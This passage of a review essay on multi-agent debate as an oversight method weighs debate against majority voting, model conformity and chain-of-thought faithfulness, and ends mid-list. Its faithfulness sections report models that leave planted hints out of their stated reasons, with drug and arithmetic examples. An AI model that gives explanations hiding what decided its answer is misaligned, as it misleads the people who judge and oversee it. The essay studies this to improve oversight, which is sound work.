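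*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides a benchmark for testing how well models judge research proposals without a debate. To build it, experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Combining this discussion with a filter for strongly held opinions raised the estimated agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, and another researcher would agree on which proposal is better an estimated 77% of the time.

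The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs. Almost all the others scored statistically close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at practical tasks.

The benchmark has so few pairs that each model's score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so small differences between models mean little. It also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed. A LessWrong reader of *TASTE* objected that the judges lacked the resources to form a considered opinion. Baig and colleagues expect that future models could catch up, and Fable 5 already reached 69% on proposals addressing different research questions.

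Models do much better when experiments give them feedback. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and let them design experiments and learn from the results. It counted a model as twice as good as the best human expert if the model reached the same score with half the computing power for its experiments. By that measure, the leading models' ability has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The weakness that TASTE found may therefore be in judging a plan before any results exist, rather than in research judgment as a whole.

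A critic of a research proposal would have to judge it before any results exist. If Elasky's first condition applies to such questions, the critic has to recognise a bad proposal more reliably than the judge does. A critic whose choices are close to chance would be of little help, however carefully the judge checked its objections.

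## Do the debating voices hold different positions?

In judged debate, the debaters can disagree to the end because a separate judge decides. Multi-agent debate normally has no judge, so the group's answer depends on which models change their answers. Discussion can help only if the models contribute different answers or reasons and switch away from wrong answers more often than right ones.

### How a discussion runs

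Du and colleagues had copies of a model revise their answers after reading one another's, mainly using three copies and two rounds of debate. In each round, a program pasted the other copies' latest responses into each copy's instructions and asked for an updated answer that used them "as additional advice". If the copies still disagree at the end, later studies usually take the most common answer.

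These instructions don't require any copy to attack or defend an answer. However, wording that made copies more stubborn about their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers.

When asked for the sum of six numbers on the faces of a cube, the three copies chose three different options, so a vote would have tied. After one round of debate, they all chose the right one. Du and colleagues also found cases in which every copy started out wrong but the group reached the right answer. A vote on their first answers could never do this, though a few examples do not show how often it happens.

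Debate also improved the accuracy of short biographies of computer scientists, from 66% for a single copy to 74%. The copies tended to disagree about facts they were unsure of and then leave them out. There was no vote to compare this with, because votes are harder to count between biographies than between numbers.

### What a vote achieves without discussion

Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such models, the figure is 83.7%. The gain disappears if the models always make the same mistakes.

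*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured how much of the benefit of multi-agent debate comes from voting alone. Five copies of a small model answered seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The table shows average accuracy when every copy could read all the others' responses.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
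| Majority vote of five, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Debate usually beat a single copy of the model, but the vote did better than debate, and longer debates did worse. With Qwen, the vote's whole lead over two rounds of debate came from plain arithmetic, where a single copy was right 81% of the time, the vote 99%, and the group only 76% after two rounds. On the other six tasks, the vote scored 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, the vote stayed ahead of debate even without arithmetic.

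Du's team had found a large advantage for debate over voting on the same task, arithmetic. The effect of discussion evidently depends heavily on the model and the set-up.

Results were similar overall for a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. On grade-school mathematics, it scored 75.7% alone, 94.3% with a vote and 94.0% after two rounds of debate. Comparing the debate only with the single copy would credit discussion with an 18-point gain that voting alone could provide.

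### Why discussion might add nothing

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model of how the copies influence one another. Each copy's belief is like an urn that holds, for example, seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one. The copy answers by drawing a ball, so it has a 70% chance of being right. In a group of three, it then reads every copy's answer, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each.

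On average, 2.1 of the three answers are right, so the urn ends up with an average of 9.1 balls out of 13 for the right answer, which is still 70%. In a single debate, the copy's belief in the right answer might rise to 77% because all three answers were right, or fall to 54% because all three were wrong, but these changes average out over many debates. Mathematicians call this a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

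This result is about the average copy, but the vote can get slightly worse. In the urn example, a second vote after one round would be right 78.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the first, because copies that have read the same answers are more likely to make the same mistakes. A stronger version of this effect might explain the arithmetic result. If discussion makes the copies agree without making the average copy more accurate, the group does little better than one copy.

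The proof assumes that each copy's belief in the right answer matches the average belief of the copies it reads. It also assumes that the copies count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a flawless argument counts the same as a lucky guess. This second assumption rules out the supposed benefit of debate, that good arguments carry more weight than bad ones. The theorem therefore shows what happens if models treat one another's responses as votes, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

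Choi's team found that the five copies' average accuracy stayed almost the same from round to round, as the theorem predicts. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) offers more direct evidence by measuring how often GPT-4o changed its answers to difficult exam questions. The model changed more than a third of its answers when it reconsidered the questions alone. Showing it other copies' answers raised that rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, and showing it their full reasoning added only about four more. Most of the other copies' influence therefore came from their answers, although some other models did not follow this pattern.

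### Can good arguments break the pattern?

Several papers accept the theorem but change its assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes starting with more varied answers, which makes it more likely that the right one is among them, and giving confident answers more weight. If more confident answers are more likely to be right, this weighting moves the average belief towards the truth. In the urn example, if right answers added two balls and wrong ones added one, the average belief in the right answer would rise from 70% to about 74% in one round.

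That remedy works only if confidence is a good guide to correctness. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Group Perspective Matters* that language models are often highly confident in wrong reasoning, so giving confidence more weight may spread mistakes. They instead train a separate program, based on whether the group's final answer is right, to choose which of the other models' responses each model reads.

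*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that the urn model omits a step: real models criticise what they read before they update their answers. Training can make this criticism favour the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) sets Choi's theorem beside a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote. Hu's proof requires, among other conditions, that at least one debater starts with the right answer. The two proofs are compatible because they make different assumptions about what models learn from one another.

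The answer may also change as models improve. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that debate gave the small model Qwen2.5-3B little advantage over voting, while the newer Qwen3-4B kept an advantage from round to round.

Choi and colleagues locked in any right answer as soon as a copy produced it, to see how much accuracy could improve. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds was 82.9%, compared with 76.9% from voting. Nobody could do this in practice, since it requires an answer key. The researchers also nudged the copies towards the majority's answer, which needs no key. This improved on ordinary debate but reached 76.3% at best, so a plain vote was simpler and slightly more accurate.

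The strongest evidence that discussion can improve answers comes from logic puzzles. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested models on puzzles where they had to work out which characters always tell the truth, which always lie, and which are spies, who may do either. After proposing a full solution, the models discussed one character at a time, and each model then decided whether to change its answer for that character.

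| Characters in the puzzle | Vote on the first answers | Vote after debate | Average model before debate | Average model after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% | 69.3% | 35.3% | 77.1% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 46.7% | 27.1% | 55.6% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 36.0% | 22.7% | 44.9% |

The group's improvement looks larger than it is. The first vote was a weak baseline because it settled each character's role separately, so it could combine several models' answers into a solution that none of them had proposed. A stronger model could also break ties in the final vote. However, neither problem affects the last two columns, where the average model's accuracy roughly doubled. This conflicts with Choi's theory, which predicts that the average stays flat.

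Some of that improvement may have come from going through the puzzle again step by step rather than from the exchange. The researchers did not report a comparison in which each model did this alone. Still, debate suits puzzles, because if one model points out that a proposed role contradicts a character's statement, the others can check the contradiction. Elasky's team found that AI judges benefited from a critic under similar conditions.

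### When models give up right answers

Discussion becomes harmful when models follow the group without checking its claims. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten teams of three models, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B, on questions about common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. The study compared a vote on the models' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate.

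On common-sense questions, all ten teams did worse after debating, though some of the declines were small enough to be due to chance. Seven teams did worse on general knowledge, and six did better on mathematics. Overall, models that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model agreed with it.

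Wynn and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the models that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. The instruction made no significant difference, and in many cases the models gave up right answers even more often. A model that cannot tell which argument is better might reasonably treat agreement among the other models as evidence, whatever the payoff, so the models may not have been knowingly choosing agreement over accuracy.

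Counting every changed answer as conformity would exaggerate the influence of peers, because models also change their answers for no apparent reason. The GPT-4o experiment therefore measured conformity only on answers that the model kept when it reconsidered a question alone. After seeing its peers' answers, the model switched to one of them in about 29% of these cases. These switches made up only 39% of all the changes it made after seeing peers' answers.

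In the logic puzzles, a model's ability mattered a lot when most of its team was wrong about a character. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer in 34.4% of these cases, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% of them in one team. Models that began in a correct majority stayed right at least 97% of the time. Wu, Li and Li found that overturning a wrong majority was relatively rare but contributed more to a team's final accuracy than any other kind of change.

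### Does it help to mix different models?

A mixed team is more likely to produce the right answer, but the models also have to choose it, and a weak model can make a stronger one less accurate. When Wynn and colleagues had one Llama debate two copies of Mistral, accuracy on general knowledge fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. A team with one of each model improved from 57.8% to 63.4%, still well below the 82.6% that GPT-4o-mini achieved alone.

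On the logic puzzles, a team of different strong models did slightly better than several copies of one strong model. Changing the order of discussion, adding another round or showing confidence scores barely helped teams made up only of weak models.

Giving copies of the same model different roles is an easier way to create variety. Choi and colleagues asked copies of Qwen to answer as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer. On medical questions, the copies scored 84.2% after debate and 82.4% when they voted instead. On school mathematics, with similar roles, they scored 80.3% after debate and 93.7% with a vote. A role changes how a copy presents itself but doesn't give it medical knowledge that the other copies lack.

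### Fifty questions of opinion

All these experiments used questions with right answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) instead used 50 survey questions on political and social issues, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. In groups of two or three, each model first chose an answer and wrote a paragraph defending it. The models then took turns replying to one another, and with each reply a model also reported how far it agreed with the other's argument and restated its own position.

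Some groups consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, others consisted of three GPT-5.6 models, and mixed groups combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, which come from other developers. Qian assigned each turn a tone. Friendly instructions encouraged common ground, hostile ones required the model to test positions hard and not agree without good reason, and neutral ones added nothing. The study measured five things.

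| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| How far models reported agreeing with a peer's argument | They strongly agreed in 70.7–96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5–19.3% of hostile ones |
| Whether the text of a reply matched that report | A model from outside the group gave the same rating for 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| How often a model chose a new answer after a turn | In 4.1–5.2% of turns |
| How strongly a model held its position | The chosen answer kept an average probability above 90%, but one of the two models tested became less sure of its reasons |
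| Whether a model's last answer matched its first | It did in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

The instructions changed how much disagreement the models expressed, but not their conclusions. Even under hostile instructions, copies of the same model mostly moved from strong agreement to qualified agreement. Groups of different models expressed more disagreement but changed their answers about as rarely as the copies did.

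In one exchange, Terra and Inkling both completely rejected the idea that university education matters more for boys than for girls. Terra, instructed to be hostile, objected that university does not suit everyone and is not a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both points and rewrote its reasons, but kept its answer. A reader would see a real argument, although the two models agreed on the answer throughout.

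Many answers probably stayed the same because the models had little to disagree about. Even with neutral instructions, they strongly agreed with 64.7–92.4% of the arguments they read. To create more opposition, Qian secretly instructed one model in a mixed pair to argue against the other's central conclusion. This raised the share of replies in which the other model leaned towards disagreement from 25.7% to 76.0%, but that model changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the intervention.

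Much of this firmness seems to come from having already given an answer. Qwen gave the option it would choose a probability of 45.9% before it answered and 93.0% once its answer was part of the conversation. Qian attributes this jump to having stated an answer rather than to the debate. Readers can therefore infer little about the strength of a model's case from its firmness.

The models sometimes changed their answers. When a peer disagreed and a model then strongly agreed with the objection, the model chose a new answer in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the group, though each type of group had only 16 to 20 such cases. One model switched after a peer pointed out the ordinary reading of the survey question, which the model had not considered. Qian suggests that such cases are rare because every member has the same instructions and much the same knowledge, and recommends giving members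 different information or tools. The study did not test this.

These models were much less swayed by their peers than the models in the earlier conformity experiments. The studies used different models and different questions, so it isn't clear whether newer models conform less or whether opinions are harder to change than answers to exam questions.

Keeping an opinion can be reasonable. Two residents who understand each other perfectly well may still disagree about car-free streets because one cares most about clean air and the other about easy access by car. A debate that pushed them towards one answer would hide a disagreement that the city council needs to know about. But it would be a fault if one of them ignored a relevant fact, such as that the plan already exempts disabled drivers. Qian's figures don't show which of these happened, because the study counted changes of opinion without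 judging whether the arguments justified them.

### Several voices inside one model

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for debate within individual reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, proposes that these models do better partly because their chains of thought resemble a conversation between people with different views.

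The researchers had two reasoning models and four ordinary ones work through 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four conversational behaviours in each chain of thought: asking and answering a question, shifting to another approach, contradicting an earlier idea, and reconciling two ideas. On a chemistry problem, for example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 interrupted itself with "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, never corrected itself and gave a wrong answer.

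Across all the problems, DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought were about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to contain questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to contain shifts in perspective, after adjusting for their greater length. These behaviours were more common on harder problems.

#### How the researchers counted perspectives

Gemini also estimated how many perspectives each chain of thought contained. It described each perspective's expertise, filled in a short personality questionnaire for it, and assigned every word in the chain of thought to one of the perspectives. In the chemistry example, it found five, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions. The reasoning models averaged roughly three perspectives, and the ordinary models one or two.

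To check this method, Kim and colleagues gave Gemini 1,196 transcripts of public debates between people, with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers closely matched the true numbers, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means a perfect match in order. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person in debates with two speakers and 69% in those with four.

This is good evidence that Gemini can tell speakers apart when a text has several. The personality scores warrant more caution because the team did not check them against the real speakers' personalities. The test cannot show that a single model's chain of thought contains several speakers, because every transcript in it had more than one. That model may simply have learned to use words such as "wait" and "but" when a solution needs checking. Kim and colleagues leave open whether its text is a discussion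 among simulated people or one mind's imitation of such a discussion.

#### Does conversation improve the answers?

More capable models might just happen to write more conversationally. To test for a causal link, the researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that tends to appear with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They then strengthened or weakened this pattern while the model worked on 1,024 number puzzles. For example, it might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

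Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. The model's text also contained more questions to itself, more self-contradictions and more checks of its results. Weakening the pattern made the text less conversational, but accuracy fell only to 23.8%, so it is doubtful that conversation was essential to the model's original accuracy. The pattern might also improve checking and produce conversational language without either causing the other.

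The training experiments address this problem better. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the number puzzles and rewarded it only for right answers and correct formatting. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. Its output also began to include more self-questioning and self-contradiction, although neither was directly rewarded.

They also first trained some models on dialogues and others on monologues, with the same problems and correct answers in both. After 40 steps of further training, the dialogue version of Qwen had reached about 38% accuracy and the monologue version 28%. With Llama 3.2 3B, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. First training a model on dialogues about number puzzles also helped it learn faster to recognise false political headlines.

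These results are strong evidence that a conversational format can help small models learn. At least for Qwen, the format may mainly make learning faster, since a version without any preparation eventually caught up. The experiments do not show that the same training would help much larger models.

The experiments also do not show that a conversational chain of thought is easier to inspect. They measured whether the final answers were right. People read some of the chains of thought to check Gemini's labels, but nobody tested whether readers could find errors more easily or work out what an answer was based on. The study did not measure faithfulness either, so the conversation might help a model reach an answer while leaving out what decided it.

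Training for accuracy also does not reward a model for continuing the conversation for a reader's benefit. In the Qwen experiment, perspective shifts became more common until about step 160, then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them.

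## Does a debate transcript show how the answer was reached?

A transcript can be easy to follow and well supported by evidence, yet still misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Suppose a model must choose a drug for a patient with a dangerously slow heartbeat, and its instructions include a remark that a senior doctor favours atropine. The model picks atropine because of that remark, then writes a clear account of how the drug speeds up the heart. A medical student could follow the account and a pharmacology textbook would support it, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the remark that decided the answer. If the model had written only "I followed the senior doctor", its explanation would have been faithful but given the reader little reason to trust the choice.

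Each property needs its own test. Researchers can check whether a transcript is readable by asking people questions about it, and whether it is well supported by comparing its claims with the sources. To check whether it is faithful, they have to experiment on the model, for example by removing the doctor's remark to see whether the answer changes.

### What a single model leaves out

Experiments with planted hints show that models often fail to mention what influenced them. According to *Lie to Me*, earlier evaluations found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints as little as 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The paper also reports that open models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking they wrote before answering, but in only 28.6% of their answers.

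The paper suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then leave it out of their answers. But these figures come from a keyword search, and a model that writes "the professor suggests B, but I'll check" has mentioned the hint without admitting that it mattered. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) is stricter, requiring the response to make clear that the hint led the model to its final answer. By that standard, the thinking might score below 87.5%. The gap between thinking and answers still matters for debate, because opponents and judges normally see only the finished arguments.

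Training may make the problem worse. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 experiment in which rewarding a model only for correct answers lowered its faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing its accuracy. It also cites an experiment that corrupted individual steps in a chain of thought. Steps stopped affecting the answer about 70 to 85% of the way through, which suggests the answer was fixed before the model finished writing.

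A model can easily leave a hint out of its written reasoning, since it can copy the suggested answer without writing down any work. On a long calculation, it may need the written steps, so they are more likely to show what it did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 post from the evaluation organisation METR arguing that a chain of thought may be highly informative despite being "unfaithful".

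### What an opponent can find out

An opponent can expose flaws in what a debater writes, such as a false claim, a contradiction or a quotation that doesn't support the conclusion. Readers often need this help. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) put errors into models' reasoning and asked people whether they noticed a problem. People who noticed the error trusted the model much less, but those who missed it trusted the model about as much as if the reasoning had been sound.

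An opponent can also ask questions. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a system that extracts the facts from a model's explanation, then writes yes-or-no questions whose answers the explanation implies. Answers that contradict the explanation are a reason to distrust it, but consistent answers don't show that it is faithful. The model that chose atropine could answer every question about pharmacology correctly without mentioning the senior doctor.

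Asking a model directly about an influence sometimes works. In an example from *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), a model is asked to add 15 and 27 and given a hint that the answer is 40. It answers 40 without mentioning the hint, but when asked, it reports having noticed it. The paper treats such cases as deliberate omission. However, the hint is still in the conversation when the model answers the follow-up question, so the model may be reading it again. Noticing the hint also doesn't show that the model used it. The wrong sum is better evidence of use than the model's report, because it matches the hint and the correct sum is 42.

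A debater's change of mind also doesn't prove that the opponent found a real weakness. *Who Flips?* (2026) measures how often models abandon a correct answer after reading an argument for a wrong one. Either the same model or another one writes the argument on request. Every change of answer in this experiment is from right to wrong, however damaging the criticism looks in the transcript.

An opponent with the same instructions could point out the senior doctor's remark and suggest that it decided the answer. To show that it did, someone would have to run the model again without the remark, which doesn't happen in ordinary debates. The judge could rely on the result of such an experiment instead of choosing between two accounts of what the model was thinking.

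### When agents agree for different reasons

Developers of multi-agent systems often treat agreement as a sign that an answer is reliable. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) asked whether agents that agree on an answer also agree on the reasons. In their opening example, three agents recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but give three incompatible explanations of how it works.

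In the main experiment, three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answered 500 medical questions from MedQA, with four options each, and 499 from MedThink-Bench, with seven or eight options on average. Each copy answered separately, then read the others' responses and answered again. A program split each response into steps and matched each step with the closest step from another copy that had chosen the same answer. It measured how often the matched steps contradicted each other and scored their similarity in meaning, with a maximum of 1.

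| | MedQA: contradictions | MedQA: similarity | MedThink: contradictions | MedThink: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate, before | 10.4% | 0.801 | 14.4% | 0.801 |
| Ordinary debate, after | 3.5% | 0.787 | 5.4% | 0.769 |
| Debate with named grounds, before | 11.7% | 0.835 | 13.7% | 0.836 |
| Debate with named grounds, after | 9.8% | 0.912 | 12.7% | 0.914 |

After an ordinary debate, the agents contradicted one another less, but their reasons were less alike. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion. They think the agents removed disputed steps without replacing them with shared ones, and sometimes adopted another agent's answer without its reasoning.

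The fall in contradictions may not be real, because the program could compare reasons only when at least two agents agreed. This requirement excluded 0.4% of MedQA questions and 5.6% of MedThink questions before debate, but 15.2% and 14.2% afterwards, and these were probably harder questions. If every excluded question counted as a complete contradiction, the rates after debate would be 18.2% and 18.8%. Agents that voted without debating had rates of 10.8% and 16.1%, so debate would appear to increase contradictions. That assumption is deliberately extreme, but the true rates after debate could lie anywhere between the reported rates and these upper limits.

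The MedQA exclusions are also hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy of 84.2% after debate. If that figure covers all 500 questions, the agents must have been right on 421 of the 424 questions where they had a majority answer. It seems more likely that the researchers calculated accuracy on a different basis, or that the program excluded some questions for reasons other than disagreement.

The evidence for the fall in similarity is stronger, but the fall is small. On a combined measure of contradiction and similarity, debating agents did not differ reliably from voting agents on MedQA and scored slightly lower on MedThink. The difference was much larger when Wang and Yang repeated the test with Llama 3.3 on 100 MedThink questions.

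#### Are different reasons a bad sign?

Two doctors who reach the same diagnosis, one from a blood test and the other from a scan, give a patient more reason for confidence than two who both cite the blood test. Wang and Yang's measure would score the first pair lower. They examined the 50 correct answers with the least similar reasoning from each set of questions and classed "complementary reasoning", meaning different reasons that don't conflict, as a severe failure. It accounted for 23 of the MedQA cases and 18 of the MedThink cases. Only two MedQA cases and one MedThink case involved contradictory premises like those in the atropine example.

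Medically trained readers also saw more agreement than the term "illusion" suggests. Three of them rated 50 pairs of responses from 1 to 5 for how closely the reasoning matched. The lowest third of pairs by automatic score still averaged 4.00, which means the responses shared the same core reasoning and key facts. The automatic scores of those pairs were close to the average for ordinary debates on MedThink.

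More worryingly, the final responses of agents that debated showed less of the reasoning that experts consider important. For each MedThink question, experts had listed two to six steps that a good answer should contain. Agents that voted without debating covered 88.8% of these steps, and agents that debated covered 80.2%. The prompt might partly explain the difference. It asked the agents to "think step by step" in their first answers but did not repeat this for their second ones, although a general instruction to reason in steps remained.

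#### Making agents name their grounds

Wang and Yang then changed the instructions. Agents had to support each claim with a medical fact, mechanism or guideline. In the second round, they also had to say whether they agreed with, disagreed with or extended the other agents' claims. Similarity rose sharply, and the agents reached a majority on almost every question. They covered 85.6% of the experts' steps, more than in ordinary debate but fewer than with voting alone.

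Some of the increase in similarity could come from the shared format, but removing the labels from the text reduced the effect by only 6 to 10%. A more serious problem is that agents that have to respond to one another's claims may repeat them, which would make their responses more alike even if the claims had not influenced any agent's answer. Debate was also 2.4 to 6 points less accurate than voting, though these differences could be due to chance.

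However, the format makes a transcript easier to check. Contradictory premises appeared in 12 and 15 of the 50 least similar cases, compared with two and one in ordinary debate. When agents have to name their grounds, they may reveal disagreements that vague prose would hide. But Wang and Yang say they did not measure whether any single agent's reasons were faithful.

### Does debate lose touch with the evidence?

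*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) argues that debate can preserve a correct answer while weakening the reasoning behind it. Its main measure, the Supported Faithfulness Score, compares a response with the evidence the model received. GPT-4o splits the response into small claims. A claim scores zero if no passage in the evidence implies it. Otherwise, its score reflects how closely its meaning matches the best passage. The final score is the average across claims, from 0 to 1.

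Despite its name, the score measures whether the supplied evidence supports a debater's statements. A model could choose an answer from memory, then describe the evidence accurately and score well. The score may also penalise useful criticism. If an abstract reports that a drug reduced deaths by 20%, a debater who repeats this will score highly, while one who points out that the result may not apply to older patients could get zero because no passage supports the point.

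Shin tested 16 methods with GPT-4o on 300 scientific claims. These are some of the results:

| Method | Accuracy | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 58.8% | 0.349 |
| One model reasoning through Socratic questions | 54.1% | 0.221 |
| SocraSynth, a debate over several rounds | 48.1% | 0.213 |
| DebateCV, another form of debate | 51.7% | 0.200 |
| Debate ending in a majority vote | 53.6% | 0.006 |
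| Self-questioning without rereading the evidence | 35.3% | 0.308 |
| Questioning that returns to the evidence | 48.2% | 0.343 |

DebateCV kept 88% of the direct answer's accuracy but lost 43% of its support score, a combination Shin calls the Debate Trap. But a single model reasoning through Socratic questions scored almost as low as the debates, so the cause may be long, exploratory reasoning in general. The questioning method that Shin recommends restored the support score but was less accurate than DebateCV.

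The ranking is different on FActScore, which checks whether individual statements are factually correct without requiring the supplied evidence to support them. SocraSynth scored 0.59 and the direct answer 0.32. The debate's claims were apparently more often true but less often drawn from the supplied evidence.

#### What the information bound covers

Shin also offers a theorem to explain the loss of support. It uses mutual information, which measures how much reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write E for the evidence and Oᵗ for what the agents write in round t. If each round depends only on the previous one, then

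I(E; Oᵗ⁺¹) ≤ I(E; Oᵗ).

Suppose the evidence consists of three trials, each equally likely to have succeeded or failed. The three results together contain three bits of information. If the first round of debate includes only two of them, it contains two bits. Agents that see only that round can repeat or lose those two results, but they can only guess the third.

The bound no longer applies when the agents can reread the evidence, as Shin acknowledges. The agents could then look up the third trial and add its result. Rereading removes the mathematical reason to expect a decline, though it doesn't guarantee better reasoning. In many debates, the original material stays in the conversation. Wang and Yang's agents, for example, still had the full medical question when they revised their answers.

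The theorem also concerns each round's text separately. A reader with the complete transcript still has the two results from the first round, even if later rounds dropped them. Discarding information can also help, since a good discussion might set aside a seriously flawed trial.

Shin's experiments suggest that rereading the evidence was not the main factor either. Self-questioning without rereading scored 0.308, only slightly below self-questioning with rereading and well above both debates.

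The near-zero score for majority voting is the most dramatic result, but it is the least useful for judging the reasoning because it measured only the final output, a verdict of about 30 characters with no reasons in it. A yes-or-no verdict can carry at most one bit of information, however carefully the agents discussed the evidence. The score is a good reason to give readers the discussion as well as the verdict, but it doesn't show that the discussion was poor.

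#### Why human raters disagreed

Shin had planned to compare the support score with human ratings but abandoned the comparison because the raters agreed so little. Ten people each rated the faithfulness of 30 responses in Korean on a five-point scale, and three people each rated 200 in English. Agreement was at most 0.018, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three English raters gave the same rating to only 4.5% of the responses.

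The raters agreed more when asked a more concrete question, whether the response contained an unsupported claim. On this question, agreement between pairs of English raters ranged from 0.146 to 0.583. Wang and Yang's medical readers, who compared two pieces of reasoning against written definitions, gave identical ratings to at least 74% of the pairs. People can evidently agree about some features of a transcript. Low agreement on general faithfulness is not surprising, because raters have to judge what caused the answer, which they cannot observe.

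### What other scores measure

Several researchers have tried to evaluate reasoning without relying on the final answer. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) compared an AI judge's scores with a model's confidence, the probability it gave to each piece of text as it wrote. In debates about student essays, a "Constructor" argued for a range of marks and an "Auditor" challenged the Constructor's reading of the essay. The judge, GPT-5-mini, scored both for following instructions, justifying their claims and using evidence from the essay.

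Confidence correlated only modestly with the judge's scores, averaging 0.335 for the Constructor and 0.177 for the Auditor. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers tried many measures of confidence and reported the strongest correlations. Confidence was also better at identifying responses with severe flaws, such as invented evidence, when the Constructor wrote them. Given one response with such flaws and one without, it would rank them correctly about 80% of the time for the Constructor but 63% for the Auditor, which is a problem because debate depends on the critic.

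Keramati and colleagues had not yet reported results for mathematics or factual questions. They warn that confidence and the judge's scores may both reflect rationalisations instead of the process that produced the answer.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tested how well nine models could defend their decisions on 200 moral dilemmas. An AI judge identified the type of argument a model had used and asked questions suited to it. A model that argued from consequences, for example, might have to explain how likely those consequences were. Two AI judges then scored whether each model's answers were believable, relevant and sufficient. They agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed.

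Models failed in 18.2% of the scored cases, usually by qualifying their claims rather than contradicting themselves. The test can therefore penalise a model for admitting doubt after a good question. A model that argues skilfully could also score well while defending a decision it made for reasons other than those it gives. The score measures how well a model can defend a position, which is useful for accountability, but it doesn't measure faithfulness.

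In one part of the study, Henselmans and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing the type of argument in each model's reasoning before the verdict with the type in the justification it gave afterwards. The two types differed in about 20 to 42% of the dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications, so someone who read only the justifications would overestimate how much the models had relied on consequences.

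Some of these differences may be changes of emphasis, because the judge had to pick one main type even when a text used several. The researchers had only the provider's summary of the reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted. Even complete reasoning might not reveal what caused the decision, but the comparison shows that a model's public reasons can differ from its earlier ones.

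*Ensemble Debates with Local Large Language Models for AI Alignment* (Sarabamoun, 2025) scored the quality of 150 debates about AI and society. The debates covered 15 scenarios, including whether universal basic income is necessary to address unemployment caused by AI. Groups of open models averaged 3.48, compared with 3.13 for single models. The abstract describes a 7-point scale, but the results use a 10-point one.

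Argument quality had the largest relative gain, 34%, but it rose only from 1.21 to 1.63, which is still very weak by the study's own standard. One AI model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, gave the scores, and it was also among the models available for the debates. "Alignment" here refers mainly to the topics debated. A higher score means that this model rated the text more highly, and doesn't show that the debaters would behave better or that their stated reasons reflected how they reached their answers.

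### A direct test with a planted cause

To find out whether debate helps people see how an answer was reached, researchers need cases where they already know the cause. They could create these by planting one, then comparing how often readers identify it in different kinds of text:

1. Put a cue in a model's instructions, such as a professor's preference for answer B. Run each question many times with and without the cue, and keep the questions where it makes a large difference. If the model chooses B 10% of the time without the cue and 90% with it, the cue probably caused about eight out of nine of the B answers.
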